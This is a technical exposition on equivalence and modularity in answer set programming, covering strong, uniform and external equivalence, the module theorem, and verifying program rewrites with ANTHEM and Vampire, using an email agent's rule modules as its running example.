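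M1 and M2 are strongly equivalent relative to {flagged}, so either can replace the other in any context whose rules mention only `flagged`, even one containing `flagged ← not flagged`. Such a context cannot remove the SE-model ({send}, {send, flagged}) of M1 without also removing (∅, {send, flagged}), because neither {send} nor ∅ contains `flagged`. The relativised test therefore merges the two pairs, which removes the difference between the modules. It also discards a set Y when some proper subset of Y satisfies the reduct and agrees with Y on the atoms the context may use, because no permitted context can then make Y an answer set.

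In a working agent, though, other rules usually need both atoms. Some rule has to supply `flagged`, and another may have to use `send`, for example in `archive ← send`. Once A contains both `send` and `flagged`, it also permits `flagged ← send`, so the modules fail the test. A limits which atoms the context can use, but not whether they appear in the head or the body of a rule. Inoue and Sakama proposed a more exact notion, in which the user lists the rules that others may add or delete. Eiter and colleagues expect a simple test for it to be much harder to find.

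Relativised tests are also harder to apply piece by piece, because the relativised models of a combined program are not always the ones its parts share. For example, Eiter and colleagues guarantee the usual shortcut for checking whether a single rule is redundant only if the rule's head and positive conditions all belong to A.

### Why a weaker guarantee can cost more to check

Testing strong equivalence is coNP-complete for rules without variables. Uniform equivalence is a weaker guarantee, but Eiter and colleagues prove that testing it is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which is presumably harder. Ordinary equivalence is in the same class, and both relativised notions are also Π₂ᴾ-complete. Pearce and colleagues find the same difference in complexity between strong and uniform equivalence for rules whose heads and bodies can be any combination of "and", "or" and "not".

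Uniform equivalence is harder to refute than strong equivalence. An SE-model of only one of the two programs refutes strong equivalence and is quick to check. Refuting uniform equivalence requires a pair (X, Y) that is a UE-model of only one program. Checking such a pair involves confirming that no SE-model lies strictly between X and Y, and there may be exponentially many sets in between.

Eiter and colleagues prove that even checking whether a single pair of sets is a UE-model is coNP-complete, including for programs without default negation. They turn a propositional formula into a program for which the satisfying sets of atoms, other than ∅ and the set of all atoms, correspond to the truth assignments that make the formula false. The pair of ∅ and the set of all atoms is then a UE-model exactly when the formula is a tautology, so a fast check for UE-models would also give a fast check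 for tautologies.

Without disjunction, it is easy to check whether X is maximal. For each atom of Y outside X, the check adds that atom and the atoms of X to the reduct as facts, then computes the least model. If any of these least models is a proper subset of Y, a larger blocker exists; otherwise, X is maximal.

The table lists completeness results from Eiter and colleagues for several classes of program. Each result applies when both programs belong to the class named.

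| Both programs are | Uniform | Strong relative to A | Uniform relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ |
| free of default negation | coNP | Π₂ᴾ | Π₂ᴾ |
| head-cycle-free | coNP | Π₂ᴾ | coNP |
| free of disjunction | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| free of both | P (polynomial time) | coNP | coNP |

The email agent's rules have at most one atom in the head, so in this classification the weaker guarantees are no harder to check than strong equivalence. If the rules need disjunction, checking strong equivalence relative to A drops back to coNP when a fixed bound limits the number of atoms outside A, but checking uniform equivalence relative to A stays Π₂ᴾ-complete for unrestricted programs.

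### Comparing outputs only

The refactoring that introduced `cleared` fails all of these tests when the context can supply `approved` and `internal`, because the tests compare whole answer sets. It still fails if `cleared` is kept out of the context, so a test that accepts it has to leave `cleared` out of the comparison.

*Anthem 2.0* (2025), which presents a verification tool for answer set programs, calls strong equivalence sometimes "too strong" and turns to external equivalence for this purpose. Fandinno and colleagues define it through a user guide, which has four parts:

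- placeholders, which are constants such as *a* and *b* in the prime-number programs that receive a value when someone runs the program
- input predicates, whose facts come from outside and which may not occur in the head of any rule of the program
- output predicates
- a domain of permitted inputs, which the user describes by assumptions about the placeholders and input predicates

A program's external behaviour for one input is the collection of answer sets it produces once the placeholders are filled in and the input facts are added, with only the output atoms kept from each set. Two programs are externally equivalent if they have the same external behaviour for every permitted input. Fandinno and colleagues describe external equivalence as essentially relativised uniform equivalence with projection, which Oetsch and Tompits had studied for a language without arithmetic or placeholders.

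The refactoring passes with `approved` and `internal` as inputs and `send` as the output, since both modules send the message exactly when both facts are present. M1 and M2 also pass if `flagged` is the input and `send` is the output. That guide excludes the rule `flagged ← send` from both programs because the rule's head is an input predicate. But the guide describes only how the programs are meant to be used. If a colleague puts the rule elsewhere in the agent, the proof is still correct, but the agent no longer uses the module as the guide requires.

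One proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For the prime-number programs, the guide in *Anthem 2.0* requires *a* to be an integer greater than 1 without fixing its value. But once rules contain integer arithmetic, no algorithm can decide external equivalence in every case. For example, the rule `found ← f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = 0`, where f is a polynomial and `found` is the output, is externally equivalent to the empty program exactly when the equation has no integer solution. No algorithm can decide that for all polynomials.

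### Two definitions of an orphan

Whether two programs are equivalent can depend on an assumption that seems too obvious to write down. Fandinno and colleagues show this with an example from a textbook by Gelfond and Kahl. The inputs are `father`, `mother` and `living`, the output is `orphan`, and the user guide at first contains no assumptions.

Potassco's *Orphans*, a documentation page for a family of answer set tools, describes the first program in words. It derives an auxiliary predicate for everyone with a living parent, then marks the living people who have none. In rules, with `father(Y, X)` meaning that Y is the father of X:

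```
parent_living(X) ← father(Y, X), living(Y)
parent_living(X) ← mother(Y, X), living(Y)
orphan(X) ← living(X), not parent_living(X)
```

The other program has a single rule. This one behaves as Fandinno and colleagues report:

```
orphan(X) ← living(X), father(Y, X), mother(Z, X), not living(Y), not living(Z)
```

The two programs are not externally equivalent, though both look like fair definitions of a living person whose parents are dead. Suppose the input lists Jacob as Joseph's father, Rachel as his mother, and all three as living. The first program makes Jacob and Rachel orphans, because the input lists no parents for them and so `not parent_living` holds. The single rule finds no orphans, because it applies only to people with a named father and a named mother.

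Fandinno and colleagues then also assume that everyone has exactly one father and exactly one mother, and use the theorem prover Vampire to prove the two programs equivalent. Without this assumption, the programs can disagree when a parent is missing, as with Jacob, or when someone has more than one father. If Joseph is recorded with a dead mother and two fathers, one living and one dead, the single rule can pick the dead father and make Joseph an orphan, while the first program finds the living father and does not. Fandinno and colleagues suggest that people may find such a discrepancy puzzling because they take the missing assumption to be self-evident.

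The assumption explains the disagreement well, but it would make a poor certificate. Its formal version requires every constant and every number in the language to have a father. No finite list of facts satisfies that, so the proof doesn't cover any family record an agent could load. For the rules above, it is enough to assume that every *living* person has exactly one recorded father and one recorded mother. Both programs mark only living people as orphans, so records about the dead need not be complete. If Joseph is alive and his parents are dead, a record of three facts meets this weaker assumption, and both programs mark him as an orphan.

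Whether the replacement passes depends on the version of the user guide. Without assumptions it fails, with the strongest assumption it passes but only for infinite records, and with the weaker one it passes for records people might really keep. A reviewer should read a certificate's assumptions as carefully as its conclusion and check that at least one realistic input satisfies them. Since assumptions may mention only inputs and placeholders, an agent that receives a finite record can often test them before it runs the module. Testing the weaker orphan assumption takes one pass over the living people. If the test fails, the maintainer has to decide what a missing father should mean, because an equivalence proof doesn't determine that.

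### Rewrites that add auxiliary predicates

External equivalence covers `cleared` only when the inputs arrive as facts. If a new atom just names an existing condition, a maintainer can get a stronger guarantee, one that still holds when other rules use `send` and feed the result back into the module.

Lierler (2019) uses conservative extensions in *Strong Equivalence and Program's Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs*. A program P′ is a conservative extension of P if it contains all the atoms of P and removing any extra atoms from the answer sets of P′ matches them one to one with the answer sets of P.

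The one-to-one condition is stricter than external equivalence. Adding the rules `log1 ← not log2` and `log2 ← not log1` to M2 gives the module two answer sets, {send, log1} and {send, log2}. Both have the same output, {send}, so the change preserves external behaviour, but it does not give a conservative extension because two answer sets now correspond to one. This matters if the agent lists its answer sets as alternative plans, since each plan would appear twice.

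Being a conservative extension does not by itself protect against a changing context. M1 is a conservative extension of M2, since each has the single answer set {send}, but adding `flagged ← send` to both makes their answer sets differ. The protection comes from Lierler's result about one particular rewrite. Lierler proves that if a new atom replaces every occurrence of a conjunction of conditions in rule bodies, and a new rule derives the atom from that conjunction, the result is always a conservative extension. For example, `p ← not q` becomes `p ← r` together with `r ← not q`. The new atom must not occur in the original program, and its definition may use only atoms from that program.

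"The original program" can be the whole agent, including any rules people add later. The `cleared` refactoring is therefore safe in every context that does not contain `cleared`, even one that derives `approved` from `send`. The maintainer wanted this guarantee but could not get it from strong equivalence.

Harrison and Lierler (2016), in *First-Order Modular Logic Programs and their Conservative Extensions*, justify a similar rewrite for rules with variables. Their example requires every vertex of a graph to be reachable from every other:

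```
← not r(X, Y), edge(X, Z), edge(Z′, Y)
```

Here `r` means "reachable", and the two `edge` conditions only ensure that X and Y are vertices. The rewrite moves them into new predicates:

```
← not r(X, Y), vertex1(X), vertex2(Y)
vertex1(X) ← edge(X, Y)
vertex2(Y) ← edge(X, Y)
```

The change is valid in any program that doesn't already use `vertex1` or `vertex2`, and it can greatly reduce the number of propositional rules. With 100 vertices and 1,000 `edge` facts, the original rule stands for up to a million propositional rules, one for each pair of edges. The new version stands for at most 12,000: 10,000 for the pairs of vertices and 1,000 for each new predicate.

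Larger replacements often need several kinds of argument. Gelfond and Kahl's textbook gives two versions of a planning module, which chooses one action for each time step until the agent reaches its goal. A separate program describes the domain, the starting position and the goal. Lierler, in *Strong Equivalence and Program's Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between First-Order Logic Programs*, compares the two versions:

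| Task | Plan-choice | Plan-disj |
|---|---|---|
| Let an action occur or not | a choice rule, which permits an atom without requiring it | a disjunction: the action occurs or does not occur |
| Exclude two actions at one step | a constraint that counts actions | a constraint on every pair of different actions |
| Require at least one action | a constraint that counts actions | an auxiliary atom, `sthHpd` ("something happened"), and a constraint that requires it |

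Lierler turns one version into the other through small replacements. Changing the counting constraint into one that excludes two different actions is safe in any program because the two constraints are strongly equivalent. Replacing the choice rule with the disjunction is safe only in some programs, so the proof relies on the form of the rest of the program, including that no rule in the domain description has the predicate for "an action occurs" in its head. The last replacement introduces `sthHpd`, which the domain description must not derive either.

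The answer sets of the two versions then match one to one for any domain description of this form, and dropping the `sthHpd` atoms from an answer set of Plan-disj gives the corresponding answer set of Plan-choice. Lierler calls this essential equivalence. Gelfond and Kahl had already stated that the answer sets of Plan-disj capture all plans of a given length, so the same is true of Plan-choice and needs no separate proof.

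### Choosing a test

In the table, costs refer to rules without variables unless the entry mentions arithmetic.

| Notion | What the context may add | What the test compares | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equivalence | nothing | whole answer sets | Π₂ᴾ-complete; coNP-complete without disjunction | the program is finished and takes no further input |
| Strong equivalence | any rules | whole answer sets | coNP-complete | strangers or future colleagues may add rules |
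| Uniform equivalence | any facts | whole answer sets | Π₂ᴾ-complete; coNP-complete if both programs are head-cycle-free | the rules are fixed and only the data change |
| Strong equivalence relative to A | any rules over A | whole answer sets | Π₂ᴾ-complete; coNP-complete without disjunction | other rules avoid certain atoms, and both modules derive those atoms alike |
| Uniform equivalence relative to A | any facts from A | whole answer sets | Π₂ᴾ-complete; coNP-complete if both programs are head-cycle-free | data arrive only through certain atoms |
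| External equivalence | permitted input facts and placeholder values | output atoms, ignoring duplicates | undecidable in general with integer arithmetic | the modules differ in hidden atoms and someone can state the inputs, outputs and assumptions |
| Conservative extension by explicit definition | any rules that do not use the new atom | the original atoms, one to one | a search for other uses of the new atom | a rewrite only names an existing condition |

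## When does agreement between two modules carry over to the whole program?

In a working agent, a module's context consists mostly of other modules, which use its conclusions and supply some of its inputs. A maintainer who has proved that two modules are equivalent wants to conclude that the two versions of the whole agent are equivalent too, which follows if the equivalence is a congruence. Strong equivalence is a congruence, but some harmless rewrites, such as the one that introduced `cleared`, do not satisfy it. Uniform equivalence allows more replacements, but it is not a congruence when programs are combined by taking the union of their rules. For example, M1 and M2 are uniformly equivalent, but adding `flagged ← send` to both produces programs with different answer sets.

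Oikarinen and Janhunen (2008), in *Achieving Compositionality of the Stable Model Semantics for SMODELS Programs*, make this point using the same two programs with different atom names. They restrict how one may combine the modules instead of requiring more agreement between them.

### Modules and their answer sets

In their system, a module consists of a finite set of rules and three separate sets of atoms, of which the inputs and outputs are visible and the rest are hidden. Every atom in the rules belongs to one of these sets, and no rule has an input in its head, so a module cannot define its own inputs. The rules contain no variables, but they may include the choices and weighted conditions that the solver SMODELS accepts.

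To find a module's answer sets, one takes each possible set of input atoms in turn, adds those atoms to the module as facts, and collects the answer sets of the resulting program. With `flagged` as its input and `send` as its output, M1 has two answer sets: {send} when `flagged` is absent and {send, flagged} when it is present.

Declaring inputs also gives a meaning to rules that seem to have none on their own. Harrison and Lierler use this example:

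```
r(X, Y) ← in(X, Y)
r(X, Y) ← r(X, Z), r(Z, Y)
```

As a complete program, these rules have only the empty answer set, just like a program with no rules. With `in` as an input, they define `r` to hold between X and Y whenever a chain of `in` pairs leads from X to Y. Harrison and Lierler allow variables in modules, so this one module covers every graph, whereas Oikarinen and Janhunen need a separate module for each number of nodes.

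### Conditions for joining two modules

The third condition below concerns positive dependencies. To find them, draw an arrow to the head of each rule from every atom in its body that does not stand behind `not`. Two modules have a join if they meet three conditions:

- They have no output in common, so all the rules for any output are in one module.
- Neither module contains a hidden atom of the other.
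- No cycle of arrows passes through outputs of both modules.

The join contains the rules and outputs of both modules. If one module provides an input of the other, that input becomes an output of the join. All other inputs stay inputs.

Gaifman and Shapiro introduced the conditions on outputs and hidden atoms in 1989 for programs without negation. Clashes between hidden atoms are easy to fix by renaming. Oikarinen and Janhunen added the condition on cycles because answer sets do not combine correctly without it. Cycles inside a single module are harmless, and so are cycles that run between modules but pass through a `not`.

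### The module theorem

Two answer sets, one from each module, are compatible if they agree on every atom visible in both modules. The module theorem of Oikarinen and Janhunen states that, when the join of two modules exists, its answer sets are exactly the unions of their compatible answer sets. The same holds for more than two modules if they can all be joined one at a time. Every pair of modules can have a join even when the whole set does not. For example, any two of the modules `a ← b`, `b ← c` and `c ← a` can be joined, but all three cannot because together they form a positive cycle.

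For three cases, the table compares the combinations the theorem would give with the real answer sets. Each rule is its own module, with its head as the output and the atom in its body as the input.

| Modules | Answer sets of each module | Compatible combinations | Answer sets of all the rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a ← b` | ∅, {a, b} | ∅, {a, b} | ∅ |
| `b ← a` | ∅, {a, b} | | |
| `send ← not hold` | {send}, {hold} | {send}, {hold} | {send}, {hold} |
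| `hold ← not send` | {send}, {hold} | | |
| `a ← not b` | {a}, {b} | none | none |
| `b ← not c` | {b}, {c} | | |
| `c ← not a` | {a}, {c} | | |

The combinations give a wrong result only in the first case, which is also the only one that breaks a joining condition. The module `a ← b` treats `b` as given, and `b ← a` treats `a` as given, so {a, b} passes both local checks even though no rule derives either atom from anything else. The other two cases also contain cycles, but each step of those cycles goes through a `not`. In the last case, the combinations correctly show that the program has no answer set.

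The proof that these conditions are enough uses the fact that, for rules with one atom in the head, a set of atoms is an answer set exactly when it satisfies two kinds of formula in classical logic. The completion requires an atom to be true exactly when the body of at least one of its rules is true. Loop formulas make all atoms in a group that depend positively on each other in a cycle false, unless some rule derives one of them from a true body with no positive condition inside the group.

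When two modules have a join, all the rules for an atom are in one module, so joining leaves that atom's completion unchanged. Every positive cycle lies within one module, so joining creates no new loop formulas. The joined program therefore has the same formulas as the two modules combined, and a set of atoms satisfies them exactly when its restriction to each module satisfies that module's formulas. If one module contains `a ← b` and the other `b ← a`, the cycle spans both modules, and their union has a loop formula for {a, b} that neither has alone. That formula makes both atoms false.

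### Modular equivalence

Two modules are modularly equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs and their answer sets can be paired one to one so that the two sets in each pair agree on the visible atoms, though they may differ on hidden ones.

The `cleared` refactoring passes this test with `approved` and `internal` as inputs, `send` as output and `cleared` as a hidden atom. For each of the four possible inputs, both versions have one answer set, and `send` has the same value in both. The earlier change that added `log1` and `log2` to M2 fails even if both atoms are hidden, because it duplicates answer sets. Oikarinen and Janhunen defend the one-to-one requirement by arguing that the number of answer sets matters, since answer sets usually correspond to solutions of a problem.

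Modular equivalence is a congruence for joins, meaning that if P and Q are modularly equivalent and a context module R has a join with each, then the two joins are also modularly equivalent. The proof uses little beyond the module theorem.

1. Take any answer set of the join of P and R. By the module theorem, it is the union of an answer set M of P and a compatible answer set N of R.
2. Modular equivalence pairs M with an answer set M′ of Q that agrees with M on the visible atoms.
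3. R shares no hidden atoms with P or Q, so compatibility with N depends only on visible atoms. M′ is therefore compatible with N too.
4. By the module theorem again, the union of M′ and N is an answer set of the join of Q and R.

The same steps lead back from Q to P, so the answer sets of the two joins also match one to one. The two joins are also modularly equivalent, so the result applies again when they are joined with another module. A maintainer can replace several modules in turn, with a separate proof for each, as long as every join exists.

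Modules and their replacement can be structured quite differently. Oikarinen and Janhunen compare two programs for finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. In the first program, one module selects edges so that each node has one incoming and one outgoing edge, and another checks whether the route reaches every node. The second program selects edges only at the starting node and at nodes the route has already reached. Selection and reachability then depend positively on each other, so they must share a module. This module is modularly equivalent to the join of the first program's two modules and can replace them.

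### M1 and M2 as modules

With `flagged` as input and `send` as output, M1 and M2 both have the answer sets {send} and {send, flagged}, so they are modularly equivalent.

The record-keeping rule `flagged ← send` becomes a module with input `send` and output `flagged`. Its answer sets are ∅ and {send, flagged}. With either email module, the only compatible combination is {send, flagged}. This is correct for M2 but wrong for M1, because M1 and the rule together have no answer set.

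The joining conditions distinguish M1 from M2. M1 contains `send ← flagged`, so adding the record-keeping rule gives arrows from `flagged` to `send` and back, and M1 has no join with the rule. M2 has no arrow into `send`, so its join with the rule exists. In the proof's terms, M1 and the record-keeping rule create a loop formula that rules out {send, flagged}.

A proof of modular equivalence therefore does not by itself show that a swap leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a maintainer replaces M1 with M2, a colleague later adds `flagged ← send`, and someone then restores M1 from a backup. The proof is still correct and the interface has not changed, but the restored agent has no answer sets. Each swap requires checking the joining conditions for both the old and the new module in the current context, and checking them again when the context changes. These checks are fast because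 a standard algorithm finds all positive cycles in time proportional to the size of the dependency graph.

A maintainer can also do part of the check without knowing the context. For each module, the maintainer lists the visible atoms that each output depends on positively, whether directly or through hidden atoms. If every dependency of the new module also occurs in the old one, any cycle the new module can form with the context was already possible with the old one. Replacing M1 with M2 meets this condition because M2 has no positive dependencies, but replacing M2 with M1 does not.

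A replacement may still be harmless if a join does not exist. The `cleared` refactoring fails the condition on cycles when the context contains `approved ← send`, but the earlier result on naming a condition shows that it still preserves behaviour. One remedy is to move the whole cycle into the module and compare the enlarged versions. For M1 and M2, this means adding the record-keeping rule to both, which exposes the difference.

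Oikarinen and Janhunen also consider a more permissive join that accepts any two modules whose answer sets combine correctly. For example, it allows a module with the rules `a ← b` and `a ← not c` to join another with the rule `b ← a`, where `c` is an output of the first module but has no rules. The answer sets combine correctly despite the positive cycle between `a` and `b` because `a ← not c` derives `a` without relying on `b`. Modular equivalence remains a congruence for this join, but deciding whether two modules qualify is coNP-complete.

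### Splitting sets and shared disjunctions

The module theorem generalises the splitting-set theorem, which Lifschitz and Turner published in 1994. A splitting set is a set U of atoms such that every rule with its head in U has all its other atoms in U. The rules that use only atoms of U form the bottom of the program, and the others form the top. To find the answer sets of the program, one computes an answer set of the bottom, uses it to fix the truth values of the atoms of U in the top, and computes an answer set of what remains.

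For example, U = {send, hold} splits a program into a bottom with the rules `send ← not hold` and `hold ← not send`, and a top with the rule `archive ← send`. The bottom has the answer sets {send} and {hold}. The top adds `archive` only to {send}, so the whole program has the answer sets {send, archive} and {hold}.

With a splitting set, information can only flow from the bottom to the top. No splitting set can separate `send ← not hold` from `hold ← not send`, because the body of each rule contains the head of the other. The module theorem can separate them, as the table showed. It also covers every case that splitting sets cover, since the bottom is a module without inputs and the top is a module that takes the atoms of U as inputs. In an agent whose modules form a one-way pipeline, no positive cycle can cross a module boundary, so the maintainer only has to check that no two modules share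 an output and that each module's hidden atoms appear in no other module.

A rule with a disjunctive head can seem to belong to more than one module. If one module defines `send` and another defines `hold`, the rule `send ∨ hold` seems to belong to both. Janhunen, Oikarinen and colleagues (2009), in *Modularity Aspects of Disjunctive Stable Models*, put a copy in each. They require every module to contain all the rules whose heads mention one of its outputs, and they allow inputs in a head if it also contains an output or hidden atom. An input in the head then works like a condition behind `not`. In the module for `send`, the rule derives `send` when the input `hold` is absent and derives nothing when it is present. The module for `hold` treats `send` the same way. The compatible combinations are {send} and {hold}, which are the stable models of the original rule. The module theorem and the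 congruence result both extend to these modules.

Janhunen and colleagues use the theorem to justify a rewrite that the usual treatment of disjunction does not cover. Suppose a module contains these rules:

```
send ∨ copy ∨ hold
send ← copy
copy ← send
```

Its answer sets are {send, copy} and {hold}. The earlier rewrite into one rule per head atom is unsafe here because `send` and `copy` form a loop, and it would lose {send, copy}. Their rewrite keeps such atoms together in one head and moves atoms behind `not` only across the boundary between groups:

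```
send ∨ copy ← not hold
hold ← not send, not copy
```

With the two unchanged rules, this version again has both answer sets. The rewritten module is modularly equivalent to the original, so the maintainer can use it in a larger agent wherever the joins exist.

### The cost of checking modular equivalence

Hidden atoms can make modular equivalence very hard to check. If two modules have no visible atoms, they are equivalent exactly when they have the same number of answer sets. In general, checking modular equivalence is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a propositional formula.

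Checking modular equivalence is easier if the visible atoms determine the hidden ones. Oikarinen and Janhunen say that a module has enough visible atoms if, for every choice of truth values for the visible atoms, the rules for the hidden atoms have exactly one answer set. For SMODELS rules, checking modular equivalence between such modules is coNP-complete, as is checking strong equivalence. The version with `cleared` has enough visible atoms, because `approved` and `internal` determine whether `cleared` holds, but the version with `log1` and `log2` does not.

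Testing whether a module has enough visible atoms is coNP-hard in general, although the form of some classes of rules guarantees that it does. A maintainer can always meet the condition by making more atoms visible, but the two modules then have to agree on those atoms too, and the context may start to use them.

### Finding modules in an existing program

Many rule sets have no declared modules. Oikarinen and Janhunen recover them from the dependency graph in three steps:

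1. Group the atoms so that two atoms belong together exactly when each can reach the other along positive arrows. These groups are the strongly connected components of the graph.
2. Put all the rules for the atoms of one group into one module. If a choice rule has head atoms in several groups, split it into one rule per group.
3. Merge groups wherever a rule for one group uses a hidden atom of another.

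The resulting modules satisfy the joining conditions, and their join is modularly equivalent to the original program. In the email agent with M1 and the record-keeping rule, `send` and `flagged` fall into one group, so the smallest replaceable unit contains both M1 and that rule. If M2 replaces M1, `send` and `flagged` form separate modules.

Hiding atoms makes the modules larger. Janhunen and colleagues give a five-rule program over four atoms that splits into four modules if all atoms are visible, two if one particular atom is hidden, and one if a further atom is hidden. A module's author has more freedom to change it when some of its atoms are hidden, but hiding too many leaves no small modules to replace.

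Oikarinen and Janhunen used four large programs to test MODLIST, which splits a program into modules, and LPCAT, which joins the modules again. The table gives their results for splitting by positive dependencies alone.

| Program | Rules | Modules | Rules in the largest component | Time to split | Time to rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ephp-13, a pigeonhole problem | 90,784 | 35,518 | 949 | 2,110 s | 362 s |
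| mutex3, mutual exclusion | 2,406,357 | 101,819 | 2,091,912 | 22,900 s | 9,570 s |
| phi3, dining philosophers | 14,274 | 6,217 | 2,579 | 74.3 s | 3.32 s |
| seq4-ss4, machine-code optimisation | 1,197,182 | 3,425 | 1,071,689 | 121 s | 60.0 s |

Most of the splitting time seems to come from file handling. For ephp-13, MODLIST found the modules in 0.59 seconds, and packing them into an archive took the rest of the time. Only seq4-ss4 has hidden atoms, and accounting for them reduced its number of modules from 3,425 to 1,403. Also requiring each cycle through `not` to stay within one module reduced the number to 107, so allowing such cycles between modules makes a large practical difference.

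The module sizes are less encouraging. In mutex3 and seq4-ss4, a single component holds nearly 90 per cent of the rules, so a replacement inside it would involve almost the whole program. The experiment also measured splitting and rejoining programs, not checking replacements. The researchers confirmed that the number of rules was unchanged and, for the three programs without hidden atoms, compared the sorted text of the original and rejoined versions. In many cases, there were too many rules to feasibly prove the two versions equivalent with their verification method.

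A small module can also take longer to analyse alone than with the rest of its program. The largest module of ephp-13 has no answer set. SMODELS took about 99,500 seconds to establish this from the module alone, but 61 seconds with the program's other rules present.

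## How are equivalence proofs found by machine, and how far can they be trusted?

Several tools check equivalence for rules without variables. Each turns the two programs into one problem whose solutions describe differences between them, then passes it to an existing solver. If the solver finds that there is no solution, the programs are equivalent. SELP checks strong equivalence with a SAT solver, which looks for truth values that make a propositional formula true. DLPEQ uses an answer set solver, and CCT uses a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which may also contain "for all truth values of p". CCT can also ignore hidden atoms and limit the atoms in the context.

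None of these tools accepts variables, so they cannot handle a rule such as `q(X+1) ← p(X)`, which covers every integer. ANTHEM keeps the variables, turns the rules into formulas of first-order logic and passes them to the theorem prover Vampire. *Anthem 2.0* describes the current version, which merges three prototypes: ANTHEM-1 for checking a program against a specification, ANTHEM-SE for strong equivalence and ANTHEM-P2P for external equivalence. This version accepts part of the input language of the solver CLINGO, including integer arithmetic, intervals and simple choice rules, but not counting or summing.

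### From rules to formulas

Two rules that define successors show the first step:

```
q(X+1) ← p(X)
q(X) ← p(X−1)
```

ANTHEM translates them into these formulas, where N ranges over the integers:

- ∀N (p(N) → q(N+1))
- ∀N (p(N−1) → q(N))

In the rules, X could also be a name such as `alice`. The formulas can ignore names because `alice + 1` in the first rule and `alice − 1` in the second have no value, so neither rule derives anything when X is `alice`.

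This short translation works only for rules of a suitable form. For all others, ANTHEM uses a general translation that describes the values of each term explicitly. Applied to the first successor rule and slightly simplified, it gives

∀X Z (p(X) ∧ ∃I J (I = X ∧ J = 1 ∧ Z = I + J) → q(Z)),

where I and J are integers. In words, if `p` holds for X and Z is a value of X+1, then `q` holds for Z. Rules with division need the general translation, because the formula has to exclude division by zero and pin down the quotient through its remainder.

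### A "here" copy and a "there" copy

Two programs are strongly equivalent if their formulas are equivalent in here-and-there logic, but Vampire reasons in classical logic. ANTHEM therefore gives every predicate `p` two copies. The copy hp stands for `p` in the world "here", and tp stands for `p` in the world "there". Lin and Chen's translation did the same with single atoms. *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting* defines the version for formulas with variables as follows, writing F′ for the formula F with every predicate replaced by its "there" copy:

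- An atom becomes its "here" copy.
- ¬F becomes ¬F′.
- F → G becomes two implications, one between the translations of F and G, and the other F′ → G′.
- For "and", "or" and the quantifiers, only the parts change.

ANTHEM also adds an ordering sentence for each predicate, such as ∀X (hp(X) → tp(X)), because whatever is true here is also true there.

The successor rules become

- ∀N ((hp(N) → hq(N+1)) ∧ (tp(N) → tq(N+1)))
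- ∀N ((hp(N−1) → hq(N)) ∧ (tp(N−1) → tq(N)))

Replacing N with N−1 in the first formula gives the second, since (N−1)+1 = N, and replacing N with N+1 in the second gives the first. The rules are therefore strongly equivalent. The two copies never interact in this proof because the rules contain no negation, and ANTHEM-SE skips the copying for such programs.

With negation, the copies do interact. *Anthem 2.0* compares two programs that make a relation `q` transitive on the elements of `p`. Both contain the choice rule `{q(U, V)} ← p(U), p(V)`, which permits any pair of elements. They differ in one rule:

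```
q(U, W) ← p(U), p(V), p(W), q(U, V), q(V, W)
← p(U), p(V), p(W), q(U, V), q(V, W), not q(U, W)
```

The first program adds the missing pairs, and the second rejects any answer set that lacks them. The choice rule translates into hp(U) ∧ hp(V) ∧ tq(U, V) → hq(U, V), so an assumed pair of elements counts as proved. Suppose hq(U, V) and hq(V, W) hold for three elements of `p`. The constraint implies tq(U, W), and the choice rule then gives hq(U, W), as the deriving rule requires. In the other direction, the deriving rule gives hq(U, W), and the ordering sentence then gives tq(U, W), which satisfies the constraint. The "there" copies of the deriving rule and the constraint are the same formula.

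ANTHEM splits this task into four implications. The premises of each are one program's formulas and the ordering sentences, and the conclusion is one rule of the other program. Two of the implications are trivial because the programs share the choice rule. Vampire proves an implication by negating the conclusion and deriving consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

### Completions and their two conditions

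External equivalence compares answer sets, so ANTHEM needs a formula that describes them. It uses the completion, which appeared earlier in the proof of the module theorem. For example, the completion turns the rules `p ← q` and `p ← r` into `p ↔ q ∨ r` (Hansen 2025, *Relating Answer Set Programming and Many-sorted Logics for Formal Verification*).

For the `cleared` refactoring, the old module's completion is send ↔ approved ∧ internal. The new module's completion defines `cleared` as approved ∧ internal and `send` as `cleared`. ANTHEM takes the definition of the hidden predicate as a premise and asks Vampire to prove that the definitions of the output agree:

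(cleared ↔ approved ∧ internal) → ((send ↔ approved ∧ internal) ↔ (send ↔ cleared))

This formula is valid, so the modules are externally equivalent. ANTHEM would add any assumptions from the user guide to the premises. If both programs used a hidden predicate with the same name, it would rename one, because the two predicates may differ.

The method requires both programs to be tight, which means that no predicate depends positively on itself, directly or through other predicates. Without loop formulas, the completion of a program that isn't tight can have models that are not answer sets. For example, the completion of `a ← b` and `b ← a` is a ↔ b, which has the model {a, b}, but the program's only answer set is empty. The usual definition of reachability in a graph, `r(X, Y) ← r(X, Z), r(Z, Y)`, is not tight either, and ANTHEM rejects such programs when asked to check external equivalence.

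The test uses only predicate names, so it also rejects harmless programs. Planning programs often contain a rule that a person in a room at time T is still there at time T+1 unless something moves them. The predicate `in` then depends on itself, but no single atom does, because each atom depends only on earlier times. Many of these programs are "locally tight", which is enough for the completion to be correct. Nobody has developed an effective procedure for checking local tightness, so a user who has proved it by hand can tell ANTHEM to skip its test.

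The other condition forbids private recursion. No cycle of dependencies may run entirely through hidden predicates, even through `not`, and no choice rule may have a hidden predicate in its head. This ensures that the inputs and outputs determine the hidden predicates uniquely. Without it, the proof method can go wrong in either direction:

- Take a module with the hidden rules `log1 ← not log2` and `log2 ← not log1`, and the output rule `send ← log1`. Compared with a renamed copy of itself, it would fail, because `log1` could be true in the original and false in the copy.
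- Add the hidden rule `x ← not x` to a module that consists of the fact `send`. The new module has no answer set. But the definition of `x` becomes the contradictory premise x ↔ ¬x, from which Vampire could prove anything, including that the two modules are equivalent.

Fandinno and colleagues explain the condition in terms of the logic. The exact formula for external behaviour has the form "there are hidden predicates such that …", which makes it second-order. When the definitions fix the hidden predicates, renaming them is enough to stay within first-order logic, for which many provers exist.

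### Lemmas and induction

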